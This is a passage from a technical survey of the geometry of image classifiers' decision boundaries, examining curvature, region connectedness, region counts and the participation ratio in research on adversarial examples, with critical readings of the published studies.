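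Jetley and colleagues studied how the curved directions affect a network's classifications when it is not under attack. For each class, they averaged the projected Hessians at boundary points between that class and the others, and took the most curved directions of the average. Moving images either way along a positively curved direction brought them into the class, and moving them either way along a negatively curved direction took them out of it. Changes along flat directions had almost no effect.

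They then kept only the images' components along selected directions. A fairly small number of the most curved directions often preserved most of the accuracy, while the same number of flat ones preserved little. The perturbations from three kinds of attack also lay largely in the curved directions. A network's vulnerability in these directions is therefore hard to separate from its ability to classify.

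An experiment with AlexNet on ImageNet supports this. Jetley and colleagues shrank each image from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged it again, which discards many directions. After this resizing, perturbations made for the original network changed only about 42% of the labels, but when made ten times longer, they changed 88%. Resizing also lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from about 58% to 48%.

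Curvature may not be what makes these directions useful to an attacker. Jetley and colleagues recovered practically the same directions from the gradients alone. The scores change quickly along these directions as well as curving, so the slope could account for much of the vulnerability. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly point out that how easily an attack succeeds depends on the distance to the boundary, and that in neural networks curved directions merely tend to be the vulnerable ones.

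### Curvature near the closest directions

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points around 50 CIFAR-10 images, using ten of the perpendicular attack directions they had found for each image. The curvature was much larger within the subspace spanned by these directions than within random subspaces. Some of this difference is expected, because random subspaces average out the few strongly curved directions. The measurements still show that the search found directions in which the boundary is far from flat.

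They also found that the boundary had larger mean curvatures at points between a test image and an adversarial image than at points between two test images.

The sign of their results is harder to reconcile with the distances they measured. They report that the naturally trained network tends to have negative mean curvature, both in the full space and within the attack subspace. But around the one image they sampled repeatedly, the boundary within such a subspace is nearly spherical, and a sphere around the image has positive curvature.

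That image may be unusual, or several misclassified regions may surround it, each bulging inward, with the boundary turning sharply where they meet. A calculation that follows the boundary with one wrong class at a time would miss those turns. The sign of the curvature may also be reversed in the attack subspace. Publishing the curvature of a known sphere around an image, computed with the same code and orientation, would show whether it is.

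### Why small curvatures matter together

A mean curvature far too small to see in a cross-section can change how much of an image's surroundings a class occupies. Suppose we start at a point on the boundary and add random noise of length $r$ in $n$ dimensions. The component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of only $r/\sqrt n$. The rest moves the point parallel to the tangent plane, to where the boundary has curved away from that plane.

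Each sideways component $w_k$ contributes $\tfrac12\kappa_k w_k^2$ to that bend. The squared components average $r^2/n$, so the contributions add up to about $\tfrac12 r^2\bar\kappa$, where $\bar\kappa$ is the mean curvature. The noisy point lands in the wrong class if its movement across the boundary makes up for the bend, which happens with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,\bar\kappa\sqrt n}{2}\right).$$

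In 3,072 dimensions with $r = 1$, the probability is 84% for a mean curvature of 0.036, 50% for a flat boundary, and 16% for a mean curvature of −0.036. A circle with a curvature of 0.036 has a radius of 28 and departs from a straight line by only 0.018 over a sideways distance of 1. But the noise also moves the point only about 0.018 perpendicular to the boundary, so even this slight bend can change which side the point lands on.

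The boundary doesn't have to bend equally in every direction. A curvature of about 2.2 in each of fifty directions, and zero in the rest, would give the same mean, but the result would vary more between noisy points. The formula also assumes that the curvature at the starting point holds out to distance $r$.

The percentages in *Classification regions* show the sign of the mean curvature near natural images, but not its size. The CIFAR-10 results of He and colleagues allow a rough estimate. A mean curvature of around −0.01 would explain both why most noisy copies returned to the correct class and why OptMargin had to go barely further past the boundary than it would if the boundary were flat. At that curvature, adding noise of length 1 to a point on the boundary would move it into the wrong class about 39% of the time.

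This partly supports the protrusion view, since the wrong class bulges toward the image. But the bulge is very blunt. It would contain nearly 40% of the noisy points, whereas a 45-degree cone would contain practically none. If the curvature stayed the same, its effect would grow with distance, and the share would fall to about 20% for noise of length 3.

Some evidence counts against a bulge. Random noise should change fewer labels if the boundary bulges than if it is flat, but the strongest noise that Sutton and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 changed more. Their attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary. If it did not, the boundary may bend the other way further out, or have a different shape in their two-class network.

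### Adversarial examples without curvature

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), proved that a network can have adversarial examples without a curved boundary. They studied networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and a single output whose sign decides the class. For any given input $x$, a step along the gradient of length at most a constant times $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt n$ very probably changes the sign.

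A linear classifier shows where the $\sqrt n$ comes from. If its weights are $w$, the distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w\cdot x|/\lVert w\rVert$. In high dimensions, a $w$ that points in a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $x$, so this distance is typically less than $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt n$. For a CIFAR-10 image with colour values around 0.5, $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt n$ is about 0.5, and the median distance over random choices of $w$ is about 0.34. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the gradient of a random network hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the input, so the network behaves like a linear classifier there.

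The proof does not cover trained networks, and the constant grows with the number of layers. If the number of layers grows fast enough with the dimension, a random network's output is almost constant and adversarial examples are unlikely. The result still removes one argument for pockets and spikes, because a nearly flat boundary can also be close to an input. In the naturally trained network of Paiton and colleagues, the boundary was within 0.25 of nearly every image, so training seems to bring the boundary somewhat closer to the images than a random linear rule would.

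### Curvature after adversarial training

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took a naturally trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more rounds on adversarial images. The boundary was then flatter and further from the image in cross-sections along the shortest route to the boundary and a random direction. They also found that the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss at 100 test images had shrunk sharply.

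This second measurement concerns the loss and not the boundary, and the two can differ completely. A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary. But its loss Hessian is

$$p(1-p)\,ww^T,$$

where $w$ is the difference between the weights of the two classes and $p$ is the probability of one of them. The loss therefore curves along $w$, which points straight across the boundary, whereas the curvature of the boundary concerns only directions along it. In the ResNet-18, the most curved direction of the loss was also fairly close to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

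The curvature of the loss still affects how far away the boundary is. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, $g$ the gradient of the loss at the image and $\lambda$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If a quadratic function describes the loss well, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that an attack must travel at least

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lambda}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\lambda c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right).$$

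With $c$ and $\lVert g\rVert$ both equal to 1, this distance is close to 1 when $\lambda$ is close to zero, 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 4, and 0.33 when $\lambda$ is 12. The loss gets steeper along the way, so the attack reaches the boundary in a shorter distance than it would if the slope stayed the same as at the image.

To test whether lower curvature causes the resistance to attacks, they trained networks without adversarial images and penalised curvature instead. The penalty was the squared change in the loss gradient over a short step along the fast-gradient-sign direction. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and under a 20-step attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

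| Training | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet, no attack | WideResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The penalty produced most of the benefit of adversarial training. Longer attacks and a gradient-free attack were at most slightly more successful, which suggests that the penalty had not merely hidden the gradient from the attacker. The experiment is good evidence that reducing the loss's curvature along the attack direction makes a network more resistant. It doesn't show that flattening the boundary has this effect, because the penalty mainly affects the loss between the input and the boundary.

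Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary itself and found that adversarial training flattened it. The boundary flattened more near the images than at points further away, and more in the attack subspaces than in random ones. They saw similar patterns in a WideResNet, although they examined only ten images in eight-dimensional subspaces. The training method affected curvature much more than the network design did. On MNIST, the curvatures were smaller overall, but the adversarially trained network kept more curvature in its attack subspaces than the one trained on CIFAR-10.

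Other methods that make networks more resistant may also reduce curvature. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give the example of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. This averages out bends smaller than the noise. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) changes the activation function, which each unit of a network applies to its input. Adversarially trained networks often learn to resist attacks on their training images but not on new ones, and networks with low-curvature activation functions largely avoided this problem.

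### Networks made of flat pieces

Many of these networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The scores of such a network are linear within each of many small cells, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases. As Jetley and colleagues note, the boundary's curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. The exact formula would give zero on each flat piece, even if the boundary as a whole were shaped like a ball.

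Researchers get around this by measuring how the gradient changes over a short but finite distance $h$. For any direction $v$, they use

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla G(z+hv)-\nabla G(z)}{h}.$$

The result then depends on $h$. A polygon with 100 equal sides around a circle of radius 1 has sides about 0.06 long. If $h$ is much shorter than a side, the measured curvature is usually zero, with an occasional huge value at a corner. If $h$ spans several sides, the measured curvature is close to 1, the curvature of the circle. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately chose a finite distance because an attack also moves a finite distance, and much smaller bends in the boundary hardly affect it.

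Measurements made with different distances $h$, or on networks with different cell sizes, are therefore not directly comparable. Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by training their networks with ELU, an activation function whose slope has no sudden jumps. They report that using ELU had little effect on accuracy, with or without an attack. The curvatures they measured do not depend on $h$, but describe the ELU networks only at single points. Paiton and colleagues leave the large-scale study of ReLU networks to future work.

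## Testing whether a class's region is connected and how much space it fills

To test whether an adversarial example lies in the same region as real images of the wrong class, researchers search the input space for a path between them that stays within that class. On ImageNet networks, they have found one every time. The size of these regions is harder to measure, and the most striking published figures mainly reflect the random noise the measurements started from.

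### Joining two inputs with a path

Fawzi and colleagues begin with a straight line between two inputs that the network gives the same label. If the label changes anywhere along the line, they check the midpoint and, if its label differs, move it by the smallest perturbation that restores the original label. They then connect the midpoint to both ends with straight lines and repeat the procedure on each half until every point they check has the original label.

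They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet:

- two photographs with the same predicted label
- a photograph and an adversarial image, made from a photograph with a different label
- a photograph and an image of random noise, perturbed until it received the photograph's label

The search found a path for every pair, and results for GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 were similar. The paths had ten anchor points on average and were about 0.01% longer than a straight line.

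The algorithm tries only one chain of midpoints, so a failed search would not have shown that two inputs were disconnected. Finding a path nearly proves that they are connected, but Fawzi and colleagues tested points spaced at one ten-thousandth of the distance between the inputs, so the path could still cross a thinner sliver of another class. For a ReLU network, checking the label at every point along the path where the slope of the class scores changes would rule this out. The 2017 version of the study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, states that a path always exists, while the 2018 version states only that the evidence hints at it.

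With no failures in 1,000 random pairs, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such pairs would fail. If the photographs in a typical class were split between two unconnected pieces, with a share $p$ in the smaller one, a random pair would fall in different pieces with probability $2p(1-p)$, so $p$ must be below about 0.15%. Likewise, fewer than 0.3% of the adversarial images can lie in a different piece from the photographs they were paired with. The test can't detect pockets that contain no photographs and that the attack never reaches.

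Finding a path also doesn't show how wide the connection is. The step that corrects a midpoint is an adversarial attack, since it looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. If a path had a single bend in the middle, it would stray from the straight line by only 0.7% of the distance between its ends. For two typical ImageNet photographs, this is less than one step per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale. The paths therefore run through blends of two images, some of them changed imperceptibly to put them in the class. These paths exist partly because the class is so close to almost any input, and the part of the region around them could be thin.

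The regions are also not convex. A random blend of two photographs from the same region stays in it about 80% of the time, but a blend of five or more usually doesn't.

### Paths on which the network stays confident

A path can keep the right label throughout and still pass through points where the network is unsure. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) set a stricter condition, looking for paths along which the loss for the class stays below 0.001. At that loss, the network gives the class a probability of at least 99.9%. The term "mode connectivity" comes from earlier work on network weights, which found low-loss paths between separately trained networks.

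Their method also starts from a straight line. They find the point with the highest loss and adjust it by gradient descent, moving only at right angles to the line, until its loss is low. The new path goes through the adjusted point. For two photographs of the same class, one adjustment usually removed all but small barriers, and the adjusted image looked nearly identical to the blend it replaced.

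Paths to adversarial images were more complicated. Vrabel and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet classified it as a golf ball, then looked for a path to a real golf ball. After one adjustment, high barriers remained on both halves of the path, so they had to repeat the procedure on each half. They also measured the highest loss on the straight line between the two images in each pair, for 5,000 pairs of each kind. The last column of the table shows the median of these losses as the probability that the network gives the class at that point.

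| Pair | Mean highest loss | Median highest loss | Probability at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs | 2.27 | 1.79 | 17% |
| Photograph and adversarial image | 5.82 | 5.99 | 0.25% |

A detector based on the loss along such lines was right 93.7% of the time for one strong attack on CIFAR-10, but only 69.8% for the fast gradient sign method.

The higher barrier does not show that adversarial images lie in a narrower region. We would expect a high barrier even if the region were broad, because the line from the golf ball to the disguised revolver passes through blends that contain a visible revolver but only part of the perturbation that disguises it. The comparison mixes the effect of the perturbation with the effect of starting from a photograph of something else.

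Vrabel and colleagues also found a low-loss path in an untrained network with random weights. They conjecture that high dimension generally makes regions connected. They support this with percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells of a grid join up. In 3,072 dimensions, each cell shares a face with 6,144 others. If cells are filled independently, a large connected cluster forms once about one cell in 6,000 is filled. A real network's labels for neighbouring cells are not independent, so they present the result as a conjecture. If it is true, nearly any network would have connected regions, and we would learn little about what training did from finding a path.

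### Filling in loops

Two inputs can be connected even if the region has a hole running through it, like the hole in a doughnut. A loop around such a hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region. A connected region in which every loop can shrink to a point is called simply connected.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, used the path method of Fawzi and colleagues to join four photographs with the same predicted label into a loop. They then tried to fill the loop with a surface of four-cornered patches without leaving the class. If a patch contained a point with a different label, they split the patch into four and moved any new corner with a different label back into the class. They accepted a patch if all the points they checked had the shared label, or if its corners had that label and differed by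 no more than half a grey level.

They filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet networks, including two vision transformers. Each loop needed four paths, so the study also extends the earlier path results to newer network designs. For 61 loops, they had to rerun the method or replace some of the photographs. As a control, they tried the method on a region with a known hole. When the hole was at least as large as the method's resolution, the method failed to fill loops around it, as it should.

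On CIFAR-100, they filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The other 643 reached the refinement limit, so they may still be fillable. The untrained networks also needed their scores adjusted before they predicted enough different classes, so training was not the only difference.

These results are evidence against tunnels through a class's region, but not against pockets of another class inside it. In three or more dimensions, a loop can slide around a ball-shaped pocket, so a region full of such pockets would still be simply connected.

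### Theorems about narrow networks

Mathematicians can prove that a network's regions are connected or have no closed pockets under some conditions that limit the network's width (the number of units in its widest layer).

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is connected if:

- no hidden layer is wider than the input or than the layer before it
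- the weight matrices have full rank, meaning that no layer loses more dimensions than its width requires
- the activation function is continuous, always increases and can take any value, as with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero

The proof works backwards from the output. Flat boundaries separate the classes in the space of the last hidden layer, so each class occupies one convex region there. Going back one layer means undoing the activation function and then the weights. Undoing the activation function stretches the region but keeps it connected. Undoing the weights adds directions in which the region extends without limit, which also keeps it connected. However, if a layer is wider than the one before, its possible outputs fill only a thin slice of the wider space, and the part of a connected region that lies in that slice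 can consist of several separate pieces.

A class's region can be disconnected when these conditions don't hold. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a ReLU network with two inputs and two units per layer that has a disconnected region. A leaky ReLU network with two inputs and three hidden units also learned one.

Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved a weaker result that does cover ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every decision region extends to infinity. The basic reason is that enclosing a bounded region in $d$ dimensions takes at least $d+1$ flat walls, just as enclosing a point on a sheet of paper takes at least three lines. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness of ReLU* (2020) derives the result another way for ReLU networks with a single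 output.

This rules out closed pockets, but within the box of permitted pixel values, a region can still consist of several separate pieces that each reach the edge of the box. Some of these pieces could be small.

Standard image networks are far too wide for either theorem to apply. *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) reports that the widest layer has about 3 million units in VGG and about 800,000 in ResNet. The ImageNet inputs to these networks have 150,528 values. For such networks, the only evidence that a class's region is connected comes from experiments.

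Small fully connected networks for MNIST do meet the width condition. For example, the network that Bell and colleagues tested, with two hidden layers of 100 units, cannot have any closed pockets. Beise and colleagues also found that this limit did not stop networks much narrower than the input from fitting every training image in MNIST and two similar datasets.

Connected regions may even create adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1 and trained a network to separate images within 5 degrees of upright from those tilted 15 to 20 degrees to either side. The left-tilted and right-tilted images belonged to the same class, and the network was narrow enough for the theorem to guarantee a connection between them. The path they found led through nearly upright digits, which the network confidently classified as tilted. On ordinary MNIST, they found a path between two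 images of a 5 that passed through an adversarial image of a 4.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks should be wide enough to learn disconnected regions for a class. Extra width makes such regions possible but doesn't make them likely. The ImageNet networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested are wide enough, yet every search for a path between two points in the same class's region found one that stayed inside the region.

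### Counting regions

*Multi-attacks* estimates that about $10^{100}$ regions surround each image, which seems to conflict with the path results. The estimate is based on single perturbations that, when added to many images, make the model assign each image a different chosen label. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, such a perturbation worked for every image in batches of up to about 160, but it changed pixels by well over the usual limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

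The estimate assumes that a perturbation moves each image into a random region. With $C$ classes, the perturbation gives one image the right label with probability $1/C$, and all $n$ images the right labels with probability $1/C^n$. For some perturbation to work, each image would need about $C^n$ regions around it. With 1,000 classes and 160 images, that is $10^{480}$ regions.

But the same attack can succeed with very few regions. Suppose there are only two classes, and the boundary near each of $n$ images is flat but faces a different direction. Each image then has two regions around it. If the directions are independent, the $n$ boundaries laid over one another divide the space of perturbations into $2^n$ cells, one for each combination of labels. The formula counts these cells, not the regions around any one image.

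The same holds for 1,000 classes. If the scores changed linearly around each image, and in independent directions, 150,528 pixel values would be enough to choose the labels of about 150 images, even with only one region per class. In the experiment, the number of images rose much more slowly with resolution than linear scores would predict, so this model is incomplete. But it shows that the success of multi-attacks isn't evidence of a vast number of regions.

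*Multi-attacks* gives further evidence that class regions are broad. It describes a perturbation optimised to make a classifier label a photograph of a bird as a nematode, a kind of worm, when added anywhere from 1 to 60 times. The label held throughout that range and beyond it, up to about 160 times the perturbation. *Multi-attacks* also shows a plane through a CIFAR-10 image in which the decision regions spell "AGI" and outline a tortoise, so a well-chosen cross-section can show almost any pattern.

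Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, counted regions on straight lines between CIFAR-10 training images. Networks with more regions on these lines had a larger gap between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.98 for each of three network designs. The count is therefore a useful measure of how complicated the boundary is, but it doesn't give the number of separate regions in the full space because it only covers these lines.

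### The participation ratio

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how much of the input space each class occupies. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise, with each pixel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and follow the gradient that increases the class's probability until it passes 0.9.

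They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances along the perpendicular directions that best describe the spread of the samples, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, the ratio is close to 1.

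The table compares the class samples with photographs. CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and its "classes" are phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom".

| Network | Pixel values | Ratio, class samples | Ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, natural training, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, natural training, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
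| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as accuracy under attack rose. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because a class in an ordinary network fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it.

They illustrate the argument with an ellipsoid that has $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. Two random points in the box have an average squared distance of $D/6$, or one sixth per dimension. An ellipsoid that is large enough removes the contribution of its own $d$ dimensions. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

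$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is a kind of average radius. With radii between 6 and 30 in the CIFAR-10 space, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. (The formula gives about 11 in the second case, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.)

### What the ratio can and cannot measure

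The participation ratio differs from the region's dimension, which is the full 3,072 for every non-empty perceptual manifold, including those of the most robust networks. This is because a network's probabilities vary continuously, so a perceptual manifold contains a small ball around each of its points.

The set of images that people would call a cat also extends in all 3,072 directions, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after we add faint noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel value would raise the ratio from 10 to only about 11. The table compares photographs in a dataset with all inputs that a network accepts, not with all inputs that a person would accept.

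The ratio also doesn't measure size. Points drawn uniformly from a ball vary equally in every direction, so their ratio is 3,072 whatever the radius. A ball of radius 1 fills less than $10^{-3465}$ of the box's volume. The ellipsoid formula gives an average squared distance of 468 from a random point to this ball, slightly less than the 512 for a single point. The short distances in the model come from the large radii as well as the number of dimensions.

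The way the samples are made is also likely to produce high values. The starting noise varies equally in all directions. If the class is close, each sample stops near its starting point and keeps almost all of this variation. Salvatore and colleagues measured a ratio of about 3,060 for a million CIFAR-10 class samples, while the same number of pure noise samples would give about 3,063. For ImageNet, a million samples of pure noise would give about 131,000. The variances for naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks cluster around 0.1, close to the noise's variance of 1/12. With CLIP, a string of random letters gave the same ratio as meaningful phrases.

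A high ratio does not mean that a class is close to the starting noise. For example, in a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient always points in the same direction, so the samples lose variation only in that direction. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the ratio is about 3,071 whether the class is 0.1 or 5 away from the noise.

Samples that move only a short way must keep the spread of the noise, so the method itself produces much of the link between a high ratio and a short distance. Salvatore and colleagues, however, treat this link as a successful prediction.

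The ten perceptual manifolds for CIFAR-10 don't overlap, because no input can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once. They therefore fill at most a tenth of the box of possible inputs on average, so the claim that each class fills nearly all of the input space cannot be right. A class can also be near almost every point while filling very little space. If a flat boundary cuts off a region of the box at a distance of 3 from the centre, in a direction spread evenly over the pixels, a typical random point is about 3 away from that region, even though the region fills only about one part in $10^{25}$ of the box.

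The low ratios of robust networks are more informative than the high ratios, because the starting noise cannot produce them. Samples from different starting points must have moved a long way and ended up varying in far fewer directions than they did at the start, and some look like animals. The trend across the 18 networks is therefore evidence that robust training changes where samples end up when they follow the gradient.

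However, the fixed threshold complicates the comparison. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, which leaves many ordinary photographs of cats outside their perceptual manifold for cats. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would leave every label unchanged but bring nearly the whole decision region above the threshold. Setting the threshold at each network's usual confidence on real images would make the comparison fairer.

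The measured distances are all upper limits, and they do not depend on the participation ratio. In naturally trained networks, a short move from random noise reached a confident example of each class, with squared distances close to zero, compared with 512 between two random points. In the most robust networks, the squared distance was about 600. Starting from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances to the truck class.

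The ellipsoid model does not explain why the distances are so short. It gives a distance of about 7 (a squared distance of 50), whereas Paiton and colleagues found that in a naturally trained network the boundary was within 0.25 of 98% of images. Some other property of the network must bring the classes closer together.

Fawzi and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images of random noise until CaffeNet gave them a chosen label, and each was connected to a real photograph with that label by a path within that label's region. The path experiments make the 2013 picture of a tiny pocket next to every image unlikely, although short distances alone would fit it.

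## Following the region to images that people would relabel

Researchers have found paths from adversarial images to real photographs of the wrong class along which the network always predicts that class, but these paths pass through blends of two photographs. An attacker instead pushes an image across the boundary in whatever direction raises the wrong class's score. If the attacker keeps pushing, the result is usually a noisy version of the original image when the network was trained naturally. Adversarially trained networks often yield an image that people would relabel, sometimes after a surprisingly short distance.

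### How to run the test

An experimenter starts with a correctly classified image, perturbs it toward a target class, and records the length of the perturbation at which the model's label changes. The experimenter then enlarges the perturbation in steps and shows the resulting images to people who have not seen the original. They pick a class or say that they see none. The length at which half of them pick the target class is the human counterpart of the model's boundary distance.

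People may change their label soon after the network does, much later, or never, if the perturbation hides the object before anything else becomes recognizable. The outcome can depend on how the perturbation grows. Scaling it up tests one fixed direction, while recomputing the gradient at each step lets the direction change.

Two controls are useful. Adding random noise of the same length as the attack's perturbation shows how much of the effect comes from damage to the image alone. Gradually blending the image with a photograph of the new class always ends in an image that people relabel, so the existence of some path to such images proves little, and the informative path is the one the attack takes.

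Most published evidence covers only part of this test. In several studies the authors themselves looked at the images, and most studies with human participants used a fixed limit on the perturbation.

### The look of images at and beyond the boundary

Paiton and colleagues found a series of perpendicular directions around each CIFAR-10 image, with the distance to the decision boundary growing from one direction to the next. The image changes needed to reach the boundary became noticeable at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and only beyond the 50th for the naturally trained one. Changes too small for people to notice can therefore alter the naturally trained network's label in fifty perpendicular directions.

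Part of the contrast between the networks comes from the length of their perturbations. The adversarially trained network's perturbations are several times as long, and random noise of that length would also be easier to see. Determining whether the perturbations are meaningful requires looking at what they add to the image.

Paiton and colleagues compare two images that fooled the adversarially trained network. A ship, altered by a length of 1.12 along its 11th direction, could pass for a car at first glance. A horse, altered by 1.2 along its first direction, is still clearly a horse. Spread evenly, either length would change each colour value by between five and six steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The difference is due to where the changes fall, since the ships that the network labels as cars acquire wheel-like shapes. No single length therefore marks the point at which a CIFAR-10 image becomes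 ambiguous. These judgements of what the images look like are the researchers' own, based on a few images, and they did not test them on other people.

All of these images lie at the boundary, so they do not show what is beyond it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues went past it by taking very large steps along the gradient of an adversarially trained network, and the image came to look like the target class. Attacks on naturally trained networks produced what looked like noise.

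### Which wrong classes are nearby

If the region beyond the boundary led gradually to real images of another class, we might expect similar classes to be neighbours, with dogs near cats and trucks near cars. The table gives the entropy Paiton and colleagues calculated for the wrong labels along the first fifty directions. Higher entropy means the labels are more varied.

| Original class | ResNet-50, natural | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet, natural | WideResNet, adversarial |
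|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |
| Average | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.66 |

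Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 but only six in the WideResNet. The average rise was 0.18 in the ResNet-50 and 0.07 in the WideResNet. For cats, entropy rose in one network and fell in the other. Each figure is based on ten images, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the nearby classes less aligned with "semantic proximity", or similarity in what the images show. Entropy is weak evidence for this because it ignores which classes are involved. A cat image whose fifty directions lead equally to dog and deer has the same entropy as one whose directions lead equally to ship and truck. Entropy could also be low because most perturbations lead to one class regardless of the image. A more direct test would be to count how many of the wrong labels given to animal images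 are other animals.

Distance also complicates the comparison, because fifty directions reach much further from the image in the adversarially trained network, and a wider search may find more classes regardless of training. Comparing labels within the same distance of the image in each network would separate this from an effect of training.

The finding is compatible with the wheels on the ships. A ship and a car are not especially similar, but an attack may still have to add car-like features to an image of a ship before the network classifies it as a car. Paiton and colleagues likewise note that the adversarially trained network seems to require more meaningful perturbations even when the new class is unrelated to the old one.

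### A tilted boundary

The same kind of attack can lead to another class in one network and to noise in another. For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin propose an explanation that depends on a single angle. They compare the classifier with the simpler nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at a right angle to the line joining them.

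Now suppose that the boundary still passes through the halfway point but tilts, so that the shortest route to it makes an angle $\theta$ with the line between the averages. If the averages are a distance $L$ apart, an average image of one class lies at distance

$$\frac{L}{2}\cos\theta$$

from the boundary. Going the same distance again on the far side gives what Tanay and Griffin call the mirror image, which the classifier assigns to the wrong class as confidently as it assigned the original to the right one. The mirror image has covered only a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of the way to the other class's average.

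Without any tilt, the mirror image is the average of the other class, and people would relabel it. With a tilt of 60 degrees, the boundary is half as far away, and the mirror image has moved a quarter of the way toward that average. With a tilt of 84 degrees, the boundary is about a tenth as far away, and the mirror image has moved only about 1% of the way. People would see the original image with a faint pattern on it.

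Pushing further does not help much, because to cover the whole distance $L$ between the averages, the attack must also add a pattern of length $L\tan\theta$ that is unrelated to the difference between the classes. At 84 degrees, this pattern is about nine and a half times as long as the difference and would obscure it.

Yet at every angle the wrong class fills a half-space that contains the other class's average. So the size, flatness and connectedness of a misclassified region do not determine whether an attack leads to recognisable images.

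Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST. Its weights looked like the average 3 with the average 7 subtracted, so its boundary was only modestly tilted. Fooling it on 99% of test digits took perturbations of length 4.6, which are easy to see. They contrast this with a well-known attack on GoogLeNet that uses a fine-grained perturbation with no visible meaning.

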